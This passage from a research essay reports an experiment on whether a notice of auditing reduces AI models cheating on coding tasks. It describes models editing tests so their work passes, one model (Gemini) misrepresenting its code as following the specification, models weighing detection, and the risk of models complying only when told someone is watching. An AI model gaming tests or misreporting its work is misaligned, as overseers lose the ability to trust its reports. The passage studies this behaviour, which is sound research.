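The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran 600 attempts with five models. The notice lowered the odds of cheating by an estimated 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 65 per cent to an increase of 2 per cent. After correction for testing several hypotheses, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). The combined effect of two kinds of pressure, a history of criticised failures and a threat of shutdown, was not significant either.

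The results by model, which the researchers treat as exploratory, differ widely. They added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash after the registered experiment.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

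The notice affected DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning even when it did not stop them from cheating. Among the attempts in which they cheated, DeepSeek's written reasoning considered detection in 18 per cent of cases without the notice and 53 per cent with it, while Qwen's did so in 17 per cent without it and 62 per cent with it. In one attempt, Qwen justified editing a test by reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the fix was necessary.

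The models' answers to hypothetical dilemmas poorly predicted their behaviour. GPT-5.6 refused the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas but cheated in 86 per cent of the programming tasks. When asked to imagine human impulses, it never gave fear of being caught as its main reason for refusing, while Qwen did so in 36 answers and DeepSeek in 17. Yet of the three, only GPT-5.6 cheated less when told of an auditor.

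The models also differed in how openly they cheated. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in its report in 70 of the 83 attempts in which it cheated. Gemini cheated in 120 attempts and never clearly explained the conflict, and in 64 of them it misrepresented the code in its report as following the specification.

In a further exploratory test, the researchers told all seven models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None cheated in 280 attempts, whereas the five that had cheated before had done so in 88 per cent of comparable attempts. The added instructions resolved a conflict in the original instructions and also removed the disadvantage of complying. Like Nussim and Tabbach's subsidies for lawful alternatives, they made honesty more attractive. The result is therefore not evidence that a clear rule would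 work as well when breaking it is still advantageous.

### What evidence about one channel says about the other

Okamoto and colleagues' finding about a small fine does not imply that a small penalty in training makes violations more common. A penalty in training has no wording for a model to interpret as a price, and in Jiang and colleagues' runs a penalty that was too small had little effect. Training results don't transfer to prompts any better. In Wang and colleagues' work, frequent audits probably did better than rare, heavy fines partly because the rare fines made the updates erratic. A model that only reads about a fine receives no updates, so this reason for preferring frequent audits does not apply.

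A warning can also name a violation that never came up in training and so could not have been penalised there. But a warning acts only while it is in the prompt, whereas the effects of training can persist when nobody mentions an inspection. The model may also ignore the warning, as Gemini did.

Evidence from one channel is relevant to the other when training shapes how a model reacts to a warning. Suppose a developer includes a notice of inspection only in the tasks it checks. Updates would then penalise violations where the notice appears and reward them elsewhere, which could produce a model that complies only when told that someone is watching. Volkswagen's software similarly complied only when it recognised a laboratory test. Kimi cheated 43 per cent of the time with a notice and 95 per cent without one, though these results do not establish whether training of this kind caused the difference.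 A developer who measured cheating only with the notice in place would have greatly underestimated the rate without it.

None of the four studies varied both channels at once. To separate them, an experimenter could train copies of one model under different audit frequencies, tell half of the copies the true frequency during training, and then test every copy with and without a notice. If audits in training reduced violations among copies trained and tested without a notice, the updates alone would have caused the reduction. If violations fell only when the notice was present, the model would have learned to respond to the announcement, and only an unannounced test could reveal the remaining violations.
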